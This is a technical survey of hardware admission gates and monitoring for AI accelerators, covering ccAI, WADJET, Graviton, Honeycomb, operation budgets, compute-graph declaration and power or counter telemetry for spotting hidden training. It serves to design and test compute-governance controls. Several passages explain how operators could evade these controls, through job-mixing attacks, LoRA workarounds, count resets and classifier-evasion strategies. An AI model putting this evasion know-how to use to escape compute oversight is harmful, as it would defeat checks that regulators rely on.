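gVirt shows that scanning commands at speed is practical, but it had advantages that a gate on the host link would lack. Intel's engineers knew their own command formats. The software also ran beneath the virtual machines and could block writes to their memory, whereas a device on the link has no control over the host's memory and has to make copies. And gVirt needed only to keep virtual machines apart. It did not have to decide whether the programs they ran were approved.

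Finally, the gate has to block anything it cannot parse. If it let unknown commands through, an operator could look for one that copies memory or starts a kernel. But this strictness means the gate will break often, because a driver update that uses one new command would stop legitimate work until someone updated the gate. Even a gate that did all this could admit an unacceptable job, because it would check commands one at a time and each could be acceptable on its own.

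Much of this would be easier inside the accelerator, where the command processor already translates addresses and handles every launch. Graviton, a research design that Gu and colleagues discuss, changes the GPU's command processor to protect users' data. Because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary, Graviton's designers could test it only in emulation. Another system, Honeycomb, does not change the hardware and analyses GPU programs when they are loaded. It is better to examine a kernel at loading than at launch because the full code is available at loading, but the result is useful only if nobody can change the code afterwards.

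### ccAI, a working filter on the link

The closest thing to a hardware prototype is ccAI, a PCIe security controller that Wang and colleagues built. It runs on an Intel FPGA that plugs into the server, and the accelerator connects behind it over a separate internal PCIe bus, so all traffic between host and accelerator must pass through the controller. It requires no changes to drivers or applications.

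The customer's software runs in a virtual machine that the processor shields from the rest of the host, to keep the cloud company out. Inside it, a small added program called the Adaptor encrypts data and code before they leave. The controller decrypts them, passes them to the accelerator in plain form, and encrypts the results on the way back.

The controller first applies a packet filter, which has two tables of rules. The first table compares a packet's type and sender with those allowed, and blocks anything that matches no permitted combination. The second also looks at the recipient and the address range, and selects one of three treatments:

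- For sensitive data, model parameters and results, the controller decrypts or encrypts the contents and checks that nobody has altered them.
- For commands and code that are not secret, it checks that they are unaltered and verifies some of the values, such as the register that tells the accelerator where its page tables are.
- For interrupts and routine status reads, it passes the packet on unchanged.

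Packet handlers then apply the chosen treatment. One part tracks encryption keys and related settings, another matches each packet with the code that proves its integrity, and a hardware engine does the cryptography. The handlers also include a guard that resets the accelerator after each task so the next user cannot read leftover data. The design puts the controller and accelerator in a sealed chassis to deter physical attacks. The chassis has pressure and temperature sensors whose readings a remote user can check.

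Wang and colleagues tested ccAI with three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, T4 and RTX 4090), Enflame's S60 and Tenstorrent's N150d. They ran language models on each and compared the time for a complete response with and without the controller. The controller added between 0.34% (S60) and 2.40% (T4). In more detailed tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the A100, the increase ranged from 0.05% for one short request to 5.67% for a batch of 48, which is the headline range. The delay before the first word of a response rose by more than this in one test, by 6.13%. When the researchers halved the speed of the PCIe connection, the overhead was about 4.5%.

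These figures depended on careful optimisation. An earlier, unoptimised version took about nine times as long, mainly because the Adaptor and the controller exchanged too many small messages and the encryption was slow. The filter used about 5% of the controller's lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, while the handlers used about 80%. Wang and colleagues have since released ccAI as a product, according to their conference slides.

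So a device on the host link can work with quite different accelerators, handle all their traffic and slow them down only a little. It can also hold the customer's programs in decrypted form, which an admission gate would need. But ccAI does not check whether the work is approved. If an authorised customer sends a forbidden kernel, the controller passes it on because it comes from the right sender, goes to a permitted address and arrives unaltered. Customers can also change the filter's rules through the Adaptor, whereas an admission gate would have to let only the approver change them.

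The 5.67% is not an estimate of an admission gate's overhead, because it includes encryption, which a gate might not need, and leaves out hashing kernels, parsing command buffers and tracking page tables. The tests ran language model inference on a single accelerator and did not cover training on many.

*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, by Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, proposes a similar controller for whole data centres and reports an average overhead of 1.5% to 5%. The circuit is small, at 0.46 square millimetres in an older manufacturing process, and by their estimate one controller could serve up to 2,236 accelerators running an image-recognition model. The controller also limits access and trusts the customer's code. The paper cites an earlier design, HETEE, which keeps its controller on the data path at all times and had an overhead of more than 2×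 on one image-recognition network. An admission gate would also have to stay on the path between host and accelerator for every job, so low overhead is not guaranteed.

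## Can a gate approve a whole job instead of single messages?

A gate can approve a whole job if it holds back every part until it has checked all of them. WADJET, El-Hadedy's gate for a small matrix-multiplication engine, works this way. This is harder to do for a GPU because its programs are stored as data in memory, which can change after the check. Several research designs address this problem, but each relies on a modified GPU or a trusted part of the host processor.

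### How two approved jobs can make an unapproved one

ccAI checks each PCIe packet as it arrives and then passes it on. This catches altered packets but not the misuse of genuine ones. Suppose an approver has approved two matrix multiplications, a small one that puts its result in buffer A and a large one that puts its result in buffer B. An operator who sends the addresses from the first job and the sizes from the second makes the accelerator write a large result into a space meant for a small one. Every message belongs to an approved job, but nobody approved the combination.

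El-Hadedy tested this in a software model, using 1,000 pairs of approved 12-write jobs with random addresses and sizes. For each pair, the model sent the first writes of one job and then the remaining writes of the other, switching at each of the 11 possible points. Each write carried its own authentication tag, a check value that only a holder of the secret key can compute. The check accepted every write, and in 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts the engine started with a configuration nobody had approved. In the other 3,000, the mixture was identical to an approved job because the last three writes are the same in every job. The 8,000 therefore results from the job format, in which eight of the 11 switching points produce an unapproved mixture, and is not an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed.

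Numbering the writes only partly solves the problem. If each number only has to be higher than the last, the operator can skip from the middle of one job to the middle of a later one. If the numbers have to be consecutive, the gate rejects the first write from the second job and the engine doesn't start, but the engine's registers already hold part of the first job. When the model checked whole jobs, it released no writes in any of the attempts.

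### How WADJET releases a job

The approver in this system is a separate circuit board that shares a secret key with the gate. It composes the 12 writes itself, using buffer addresses registered during setup and matrix sizes that it holds, so the operator's software has no say in them. A job then goes through these steps:

1. The approver encrypts the 12 writes and computes one tag for the whole job. The tag also covers a sequence number.
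2. The host software copies the sealed job into the gate and asks the gate to start. Until the gate has finished, it ignores any attempt to change the job.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a quarantine buffer and checks the tag. The cipher produces decrypted data before it has finished this check, so no wire leads directly from the cipher to the accelerator.
4. The gate compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted so far. If the new number is higher, the gate stores it, which uses up the approval. Otherwise it rejects the job.
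5. The gate writes the 12 values to the accelerator's registers, with the start bit last.

The gate uses up a job's approval before it writes anything, so the operator cannot resend a job that failed halfway. The wiring gives the host processor addresses for the gate's registers only, so the processor can reach the accelerator's registers only through the gate. The operator can still withhold a job, but that job lapses as soon as the gate accepts a later one.

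### Tests, proof and cost

The test system ran the matrix multiplications of SmolLM2, a small language model, on a chip that combines a processor with an FPGA. One pass through the model takes 210 jobs. El-Hadedy ran 100 passes, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It blocked all 14,700 bad ones. Of these, 12,600 had an altered tag, address, size or control setting and failed the tag check. The other 2,100 were exact copies of jobs that had already run, so they had valid tags but failed the sequence check. After each rejection, the gate accepted a fresh approved job without a restart.

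Tests cannot cover every case, such as a write that arrives during the few microseconds when the gate is busy. El-Hadedy therefore also proved properties of the release logic for all possible inputs, including that the gate never writes to the accelerator without a valid tag and never releases a job twice. To check the proof, El-Hadedy planted 12 faults in the design, one at a time, and the proof failed each time. The proof applies to the design's source code, not to the finished circuit, and does not cover the cipher.

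Starting a sealed job took about 13 microseconds, compared with 3 for a direct start. The gate itself needed less than 4 microseconds. Copying the sealed job into the gate, which requires 50 register writes, took most of the time. The extra 10 microseconds was between 0.5% and 1.4% of a job's running time. These figures exclude the time the approver takes to seal a job and send it over the network, which El-Hadedy did not measure.

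### What WADJET leaves to others

The gate fixes which buffers the accelerator reads and writes, but the operator's software fills them. An operator could replace the model's weights, and the gate would still release the same approved job. Adding a data-protection system such as ccAI would not prevent this, because ccAI trusts whoever supplies the data.

WADJET also depends on the approver controlling the FPGA's resets, configuration and key loading. A reset erases the key and the record of used approvals, so an operator who could reset the chip and load their own key could approve anything. The prototype used an ordinary setup program in place of the trusted software that would handle these tasks in a product.

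The accelerator is also very simple. Its circuit performs one fixed function, and it takes one job at a time. El-Hadedy writes that several streams of jobs would each need their own sequence register. The gate can work with any accelerator whose job is a short list of register writes ending in a start bit, but a data-centre GPU doesn't receive jobs that way.

### When the program is in memory

A GPU launch command identifies its kernel only by address, so sealing the command alone is not enough. Approval of a whole job has to cover the kernel's code, its arguments, the number of threads and the order of launches, and something has to keep all of these unchanged until the job finishes.

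*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) puts the protection in the GPU's command processor, which fetches work from the queues. The driver still chooses where things go in memory, but it can no longer write the page tables for protected programs. It must submit changes to the command processor, which keeps a record of who owns each page and rejects changes that would expose one user's memory to another. On a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, this record takes up 12 megabytes, or 0.2% of the total.

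The user's software sends encrypted kernels to the GPU, and a check on arrival detects tampering. The command processor can compute a digest of any range of pages, which an approver could compare with the digest of an approved kernel. The software then encrypts each group of launch commands with a key it shares with the GPU. A counter prevents the driver from repeating, dropping or reordering groups.

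In Graviton, the user holds this key and can run any program. To use Graviton as an admission gate, a designer would have to give the key to the approver instead, or have the command processor also check the approver's signature. The design leaves the GPU's cores and memory controller unchanged, but only the manufacturer could add it. Large AI models need to run across several GPUs, which Volos and colleagues left to future work.

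StrongBox and CAGE leave the GPU unchanged and put a small monitor on the host processor, in a mode that the operating system cannot control. *StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) built its monitor on an Arm development board. The ordinary driver prepares a task and calls the monitor. The monitor locks the GPU's registers, confirms that no other task is running, checks the page table, code and data, and starts the task itself. GPU programs ran 4.7% to 15.3% slower.

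*Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes CAGE, which comes closer to whole-job approval. The user signs the code, a description of each data buffer and the expected order of tasks. The untrusted driver builds a stand-in task with empty buffers. The monitor checks this task against the signature, swaps in the real buffers and writes the start command. The overhead was 0.6% to 5.3% on a GPU and 9.6% to 16.3% on an FPGA.

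These monitors are less suitable for data-centre accelerators. The GPUs in both projects share the host's memory, so the host processor can protect their code, but it cannot control access to memory inside a separate accelerator. For the FPGA, which has its own memory, CAGE has to block untrusted software from the device's registers for the whole job and then clear the memory. The monitor also runs on the operator's processor, so an approver would have to control that processor's firmware too.

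Another approach is to approve a recording of the job. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021) describes a trusted cloud service that runs the complete GPU software once, logs everything that passes between the software and a phone's GPU, including register accesses, commands and kernel code, and signs the recording. A small program in a protected part of the phone's processor checks the signature and replays the recording on new input, without a driver or compiler. This suits neural networks because they often run the same GPU jobs in the same order whatever the input. *Safe and Practical GPU Computation in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2023) describes a version called GR-T, in which replay was 25% faster than running the full software.

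A recording works only on the exact GPU model that produced it, because details such as the number of cores affect the compiled code. This is a nuisance for phones, which use about 80 GPU models, but it would probably matter much less in a data centre with thousands of identical accelerators.

| Design | Where the check runs | What it checks | Can the operator repeat an approved job? |
|---|---|---|---|
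| WADJET | FPGA logic in front of the accelerator | All register writes of a job | No |
| Graviton | Modified command processor in the GPU | Groups of commands, and code as it is loaded | No |
| StrongBox | Monitor on the host processor | Page table, code and data | No protection described |
| CAGE | Monitor on the host processor | Code, buffer descriptions and task order | Protection proposed but not built |
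| GR-T | Replay program on the host processor | Signed recording of a whole workload | Yes, by design |

### The cost of checking every launch

WADJET's 10-microsecond check adds little to a job that runs for a millisecond or two, but many GPU kernels are far shorter, and running a model takes many of them. If the GPU waits for each check, the added time is roughly the number of launches multiplied by 10 microseconds.

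*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) counts 10 kernels in each of the 28 blocks of Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, so each new token (a word or part of a word) takes 280 launches. When the model generates text for one user on an H100, a token takes 14.83 milliseconds, which means about 19,000 launches per second. Checking each launch would add 2.8 milliseconds per token, or 19%.

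Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, can need many more launches. *TaxBreak* (2026) reports 9,305 per output token for one such model, OLMoE, about 11 times as many as for a small conventional model. Checking them alone would take 93 milliseconds and limit the model to fewer than 11 tokens per second for each user. More careful software launches fewer kernels, but hundreds may remain. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) reports roughly 320 launches per step in an audio model's mixture-of-experts layers alone, after its developers had already applied NVIDIA's main methods for reducing launch overhead.

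Graviton's emulation made each launch 9.2 microseconds slower. Training a small image-recognition network took 53% longer, and Volos and colleagues attribute 77% of the increase to authenticating commands. That share is about 41% of the original training time, which implies roughly 45,000 launches per second. At that rate, a delay of 10 microseconds per launch would make training take about 45% longer. They estimate that a hardware decryption engine would reduce the authentication overhead to between 5% and 7%.

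Large models do more work in each kernel, so the percentage should usually be lower for them, but launch overhead still matters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that each launch takes the host several microseconds and that the host often cannot launch kernels fast enough to keep the GPU busy. If a launch takes the host 5 microseconds, adding another 10 would triple that time.

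These estimates are pessimistic in that a gate could check the next launch while the current kernel runs, since the host normally queues work ahead of the GPU. For Qwen, 280 checks take 2.8 milliseconds, which would fit easily within the time for one token. But a gate that handled one check at a time could admit at most 100,000 launches per second, and it would still delay the GPU where kernels finish faster than the checks.

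### Approving many launches at once

The best way to reduce the overhead of checking is to check fewer, larger units. CUDA graphs are an obvious candidate because, as *PyGraph* (2025) explains, software captures a graph once and can then replay it many times, with a single launch each time.

With graphs, the Qwen model's time per token fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds. If a gate approved each token's graph as one unit, it would add 10 microseconds, or less than 0.1%, instead of the 19% for separate checks. For OLMoE, a single graph per token would reduce the checking time from 93 milliseconds to 10 microseconds, if the software could capture the whole step. A real graph launch is larger than WADJET's 96-byte job, so it would take longer to check. The gate would also have to check the graph itself when the driver uploads it, but only once, so the saving would still be very large.

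Graphs also give an approver something definite to sign. Capturing a graph freezes the arguments of all its kernels and the number of threads, according to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025). New inputs go into the same buffers before each replay. The freezing is inconvenient for programmers, who have to keep separate graphs for different batch sizes.

An approver would also need the kernels' code and the memory layout, which a graph refers to but does not contain. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) saves the graphs, code and memory layout in one archive so that a model can start faster. It places memory at the same addresses on every run, so the saved graphs remain valid. For one 14-billion-parameter model, hundreds of graphs had only 22 different structures and otherwise differed only in arguments and thread counts. An approver could review 22 structures much more easily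 than hundreds of graphs, but would still have to sign the permitted arguments for each. Foundry also fills in some communication settings when the model starts on several GPUs, so the approval would have to state which fields may change and to what.

Software for running language models commonly uses graphs to generate tokens but launches kernels separately to process the user's prompt, because prompts vary too much in length, according to *CoRun* (2026). Those kernels would need their own approvals, or the software would have to pad prompts to a limited set of sizes.

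A graph can cover the forward and backward passes of a complete training step. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes this for mixture-of-experts models, where the amount of data that each sub-network receives varies from step to step. The software reserves a fixed amount of memory for this data. If a step needs more, the software discards the graph, runs the step with separate launches and captures a new graph at the next step. A gate would have to approve the fallback kernels in advance and recognise the new graph as equivalent to the old one, or training would stop whenever a step exceeded the reserved memory.

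*Boosting Performance of Iterative Applications on GPUs* (2025) found that graphs of about 50 to 100 kernels worked best in its test program, and that the overhead of creating a graph rose with its size. Even at 50 kernels per graph, a 10-microsecond check adds only 0.2 microseconds per kernel.

### Single-use and reusable approvals

Each WADJET approval works only once, so an approver can control how much work an accelerator does as well as which jobs it runs. This would be useful for capping training. But with one graph per token, the H100 running Qwen launches about 85 graphs per second, so 10,000 such GPUs would need about 850,000 new approvals every second. The approver could issue them in advance, because an approval doesn't include the input data, but it would have to predict which graphs the operator would need and in what order.

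A reusable approval, like a GR-T recording, avoids this. The approver signs a graph once, and the operator can run it any number of times. If the number of runs matters, the gate could store a run limit with each approval and count down from it, much as Petrie's proposed off-switches count operations.

Reusable approvals still need some protection against replay, because the approver may later withdraw one. An expiry date or a minimum version number would be enough. CAGE suggests version numbers for a similar purpose. The gate would have to remember the current minimum across restarts, or the operator could restart the gate and present a withdrawn approval.

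## What can admission control enforce about a workload?

A gate can enforce precise rules about which programs run, on which data and how often, but these rules do not show what the computation is for. The table lists the enforceable properties from weakest to strongest, and each depends on the ones above it. For example, a limit on total computation is of little use unless the gate can identify which kernel is running and with which sizes.

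| Property | What the gate must check | A rule it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Which kernel runs | Hash or signature of the machine code, which must then stay unchanged | Only reviewed kernels may run |
| Sizes and memory regions | Launch arguments and thread counts, against limits in the approval | A job may write only to its own buffers |
| Order | The full sequence of launches, or a signed graph | A content filter must run before the host can copy out a model's answer |
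| Number of runs and total work | A stored counter that survives restarts | No more than a set number of operations per month |
| Model weights | Hash of the weights as they load, then protection of that memory | This accelerator may run only this model |

The check on weights is the most demanding because the gate would have to hash all of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reports that even the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B take up 15.23 gigabytes. The gate would need to hash them only once per load if it then made that memory read-only. This would also block ordinary training, which changes the weights.

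The operator could still copy the weights to another buffer and train the copy, so the approval would have to list every buffer that the job may write to. Even that might not prevent low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to modify a model with little compute, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. To block LoRA, the gate would have to distinguish these additional weights from the intermediate results that every job writes, which is hard because both are blocks of numbers.

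### An operation budget

Limits on sizes and on the number of launches together limit the amount of computation. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix produces M × N results. Each result is a sum of K products, which takes K multiplications and about K additions, so the whole multiplication requires about 2MNK operations.

If M, N and K are all 8,192, one launch performs about 1.1 trillion operations. If an agreement limits a training run to 10²⁶ operations and the developer divides them equally among 10,000 accelerators, each accelerator can perform 10²² operations, or about 9.1 billion launches of this size. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's peak rate at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so at that precision an H100 would take at least 58 days to reach its limit.

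To enforce the budget, the gate would read M, N and K from each launch's arguments, subtract 2MNK from the remaining allowance, and refuse any launch that would exceed it. Counting launches without reading their sizes would not work, because multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 262,144 times as many operations as multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices.

The approver would need a similar formula for every approved kernel. Some kernels have no such formula because they loop until their data meet some condition. For these, the gate could multiply running time by the chip's peak rate, which may greatly overstate the computation performed but would not understate it.

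For language models, a few formulas would cover most of the work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of a language model's floating-point operations. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) studied transformers, the type of model that includes nearly all language models. They found that 80–86% of running time went to matrix multiplications from NVIDIA's library and to FlashAttention, a kernel that relates the words of a text to one another. The four language models for which *TaxBreak* lists kernel counts each used between 76 and 223 differently named kernels. In recommender systems, Agarwal and colleagues found that a single kernel for looking up table entries took much of the time, so a budget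 that covered only matrix multiplication would miss it.

### Why kernels do not reveal purpose

Training and inference (running a finished model) use the same multiplication. In a typical neural network layer, the model multiplies its input X by the weights W to get an output Y. Inference needs only this one multiplication per layer. Training needs two more, one involving W and the other X, to work out how to change the input and the weights to reduce the model's error. Each of these also takes 2MNK operations. If M, N and K are equal, all three launches have the same sizes and can use the same kernel. A physics simulation that multiplies matrices of this size could use it too.

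A gate might look for kernels that only training needs, but an operator can easily avoid them. In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined the training of a small language model and found sorting kernels that speed up the handling of some weight updates. These kernels took less than 0.02% of the running time, and the researchers suggest that a different sorting method could replace them. Refusing to approve weight-update kernels might not help either if the operator can build the update from general arithmetic kernels that inference also needs.

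Sizes are somewhat more informative. When a model generates text for a single user, M is 1 in most multiplications, whereas efficient training uses large values of M. A gate could cap M, which would make training very inefficient but not impossible. But companies that serve models also use large values of M, because they process many users' requests together. In *TaxBreak*'s tests of a small Llama model, processing 16 requests at once instead of one increased tokens per second almost twelvefold. A strict cap on M would prevent most of this gain.

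### Declaring what a job will do

Petrie and Aarne propose checking how operations fit together instead of judging them one at a time. The developer would declare a compute graph, which describes the operations that produce each block of data and the blocks those operations take as input. Operations in the graph would include matrix multiplications and transfers to other accelerators.

With static declaration, the developer provides the whole graph before the job starts. The guarantee processor can then reject a forbidden job at the outset, and later check that the accelerator did what the developer declared. Static declaration is the closest match to an admission gate. It suits jobs with a fixed sequence of steps, such as generating a set number of tokens with a conventional model, but not mixture-of-experts models, because the route through these models depends on the data.

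With dynamic declaration, the host or the accelerator declares each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor logs the operation and periodically checks whether the graph so far still follows the rules. This method can handle any route through the model, but a job can run for some time before a violation becomes apparent.

The choice also matters because no method can always predict what a program will do. By Rice's theorem, if a property of what programs compute holds for some programs and not others, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it holds. Nor can any procedure decide for every program whether it will ever finish, which is known as the halting problem. So no gate could examine arbitrary code and always determine whether it will exceed a training limit, for example.

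A log partly avoids this problem. It records the branches that the program took, so the guarantee processor does not have to consider the others. The processor can add up the operations in a finite log even if nobody could have predicted the total. It can also stop the job before the next operation exceeds a limit, if it sees the declaration in time and knows how much the operation would add to the total. But a log does not help with a rule that nobody can state precisely. If "training a dangerous model" is not defined in terms of operations and data, nobody can tell from a complete list of operations whether it happened.

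Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much Rice's theorem matters for accelerator workloads. It probably matters less for a gate than it first appears, because a gate can refuse any program it cannot analyse, though it will then refuse some harmless ones.

### Checking the declaration

A declaration is useful only if someone can check it. If the guarantee processor cannot rely on reading the kernels, it has to recompute a random part of each result.

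For matrix multiplication, this takes very little compute. Recomputing one entry of the result takes about 2K operations, which in the example with sides of 8,192 is one 67-millionth of the operations in the full multiplication. If 1% of the entries are wrong, recomputing 300 randomly chosen entries will reveal at least one error about 95% of the time. The operator must not know in advance which entries the guarantee processor will check, and the inputs must stay unchanged until it finishes.

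Recomputation shows that the accelerator performed the declared operation correctly, but not that it did nothing else. Ruling out undeclared work requires either a separate account of the accelerator's time or a gate that prevents anyone from submitting it.

Another option is to let developers use the accelerator only through a restricted software framework. The framework could exclude data-dependent loops so that every job has a predictable graph. It could also require developers to enter the model's architecture as a set of parameters, which would make the model's size trivial to check. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting existing tools such as PyTorch, but warn that these may have vulnerabilities because they were not designed as security barriers. Developers would also lose any features the framework excludes.

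An admission gate would complement such a framework by preventing the operator from bypassing it and sending kernels straight to the accelerator. The accelerator would then run only what the approved framework produces, although the gate would still have to verify where each job came from.

### Counting operations across accelerators

A budget for each accelerator does not limit the size of a model, because a developer can combine the work of many accelerators or continue a training run under another name. Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example therefore follows the data. Each accelerator's interlock estimates how much computation could have contributed to each result:

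1. The accelerator restarts with empty memory. Its interlock creates a new session number with an operation count of zero.
2. The interlock adds the accelerator's operations to this count as they occur. It could obtain them from performance counters, by scanning kernels or, more roughly, from power use.
3. Before the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its log, which lists every session that may have influenced the data and each session's count.
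4. The receiving interlock copies any new sessions into its own log. For a session that it already lists, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of all counts in the log is the most computation that could have contributed to the data, apart from data that came from outside the system.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept a single running total, the first accelerator would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The log takes up only about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

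The main loophole is data from outside. A developer could save a half-trained model and reload it as supposedly new data, which would reset the operation count to zero. The interlock could require an auditor to confirm that the data have an innocent origin, or proof that the data already existed some months earlier. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a system halts each run at 10²⁶ operations and delays outside data by three months, so reaching 10²⁷ operations by repeated restarts would take about two and a half years. The interlock could admit small amounts of unexplained data without these checks, but it would have to log them to keep the total small.

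The count can also miss some work, because the interlock attaches counts only to data that the accelerator sends. If a developer uses a model to generate training examples and discards the failed attempts, the log may never include the compute used for those attempts.

In this scheme, a gate on the host link could count the operations it admits to its own accelerator, but attaching and merging logs requires hardware on NVLink and on the network. The scheme offers more privacy than sending all the logs to an inspector. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could combine their records into a single signed statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or how the developer trained the model.

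### How much a log would have to record

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator may process 10 kernels per second, and that describing each kernel takes one kilobyte. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte to the compute graph every second. They consider this too much for each device to store, so they propose spreading the analysis across the cluster.

Measured rates are much higher. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that Tencent ran for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. During training, each GPU produced between 10,000 and 100,000 kernel events per minute, or about 170 to 1,700 per second. Generating text for one user requires even higher rates. The Qwen model discussed earlier needs about 19,000 launches per second on an H100, and *TaxBreak*'s figures for a one-billion-parameter Llama model imply about 45,000.

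The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of roughly 17 to 170 for training and several thousand for this kind of text generation. At one kilobyte per kernel, 100,000 accelerators in training would produce 17 to 170 gigabytes per second.

The records can be compressed because they are repetitive. Zhou and colleagues found that GPUs with the same role in a training job repeatedly run identical sequences of kernels. Their system reduces the record of one training step from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes per GPU by keeping only statistics on how often each kernel ran and how long it took. Those statistics are enough to find slow machines but not to reconstruct a compute graph. A guarantee processor could keep the information needed for reconstruction by storing each sequence once and then recording only repetitions and changed arguments.

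Approving CUDA graphs instead of single kernels would also help, since the Qwen model needs only about 85 graph launches per second. Ten records per second is a reasonable order of magnitude for graphs, but not for kernels.

### Honeycomb, a working validator for GPU programs

Honeycomb shows that software can prove useful facts about a GPU program before it runs. Mai and colleagues built it to let several customers share a GPU safely, and tested it on AMD's RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card. Honeycomb's validator reads the program's machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

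The validator proves that each kernel reads only initialized registers, accesses only the memory regions it is allowed to use, and jumps only to valid points in its own code. A kernel that passes cannot overwrite any code, including its own. This would protect approved code from writes that a gate on the host link cannot detect.

To prove the second point, the validator expresses each memory address as a formula. In one of the paper's examples, a kernel fills a block of memory with a single value. It runs in 128 groups of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes at a position determined by its group and thread numbers. The writes therefore extend at most 131,072 bytes from the start of the block, whatever the data. If the block starts far enough below the end of the permitted region, every write must fall inside it. The starting address is an argument to the kernel, so a monitor checks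 it at each launch.

This method works well on matrix multiplication, whose access patterns are very regular. It fails when a kernel reads a position from memory and then uses it as an address, because the validator cannot determine in advance what the memory will contain. The developer must then add a check that runs inside the kernel. The kernels for training a small GPT model needed 44 such checks, and those for running BERT, an older language model, needed none.

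The overhead was mostly low. Validating all 73 kernels of the GPT training program took 162 milliseconds and happened only once, when the program loaded. Checking the arguments of a matrix multiplication against 41 limits took about 0.04 microseconds per launch. The complete launch took about 8 microseconds longer, because every request had to pass through the monitor. Overall, BERT ran 2% slower and GPT training ran at normal speed. The most affected of the 23 test programs, an image edge detector, ran 27% slower, partly because the replacement driver copied large blocks of memory inefficiently.

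An approver could run a validator like this before signing a kernel and include the argument limits in the approval. The gate would then only need to do the quick range checks. Honeycomb itself is less suitable as a gate because its monitors run on the operator's host processor and depend on that processor's confidential computing. It was also tested only on models with at most 124 million parameters, on one GPU. Mai and colleagues adapted the kernels with modest effort but found it harder to make frameworks such as PyTorch use the validated versions.

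Memory isolation is much easier to prove than a workload's purpose. Isolation depends only on which addresses a kernel can reach, and the validator can often calculate these from the code and a few limits on the arguments. Where it cannot, it can require a check at run time. No comparable check exists for purpose, which depends on what the numbers represent and how multiple kernels work together. Honeycomb validated fluid simulations, language model training and image recognition with the same three rules, and its proofs do not distinguish between them.

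### Evidence from counters and power use

A gate could supplement its records with physical evidence of what the accelerator is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once per second over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. This works because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference on it, and therefore more energy.

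The researchers then tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of evasion strategies. In the last round, the simulated evader had a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy indicated that it might be detected. Such tactics initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other attacks of this kind, it detected 43–87% of those it had not been trained on. When training ran on several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6% of cases, even with strategies it had not been trained on. This is reassuring for rules about large models, although the tests used no more than eight GPUs.

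These results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software could replace them with readings from a benign job, so Rahman and Tajdari call for tamper-resistant, signed counters.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of an H200 instead of the counters. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the weights were updated. They also tested four ways to disguise training as inference, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when its training data included no examples of that strategy. The fourth mixed LoRA training with a lot of inference,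 and detection fell to 48–88%. Adding a rule based on the dip raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers had designed the rule with this strategy in mind. All the data came from a single GPU.

Monfared and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. An outside party sends the GPU a computing puzzle and times the answer, since a GPU busy with other work should take longer. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

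None of these methods is accurate enough to decide alone whether a job may run. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified other work as training in about 3% of cases. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 accelerators doing only permitted inference would produce about 300 false alarms at any time. Petrie and Aarne also expect that an operator who doesn't mind being caught could keep modifying a forbidden job until it passed a classifier. One who wants to avoid detection faces a greater risk, because inspectors can improve the classifier later and apply it to old recordings.

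Power measurements would be more useful combined with a gate's records. The gate records which kernels it admitted and with which sizes, so it could estimate how much power the accelerator should have drawn and when. A large difference between the estimated and measured power would suggest that work had reached the accelerator by another route. Neither power study tested this comparison, but it is easier than inferring a job's purpose from power use alone.

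## Does a list of approved kernels limit what can be computed?

In principle, an allowlist of kernels limits very little. If the operator chooses the order in which approved kernels run and the data they work on, a few harmless kernels for arithmetic, comparison and copying can perform any computation of bounded size. The list can still make some computations thousands of times slower, which may be as effective as forbidding them. It slows AI training much less, because training is mostly matrix multiplication and any useful list includes a fast kernel for that.

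Combining kernels in this way uses them as their designers intended. Review and validators such as Honeycomb are meant to prevent people from exploiting bugs in approved kernels, which this method doesn't involve.

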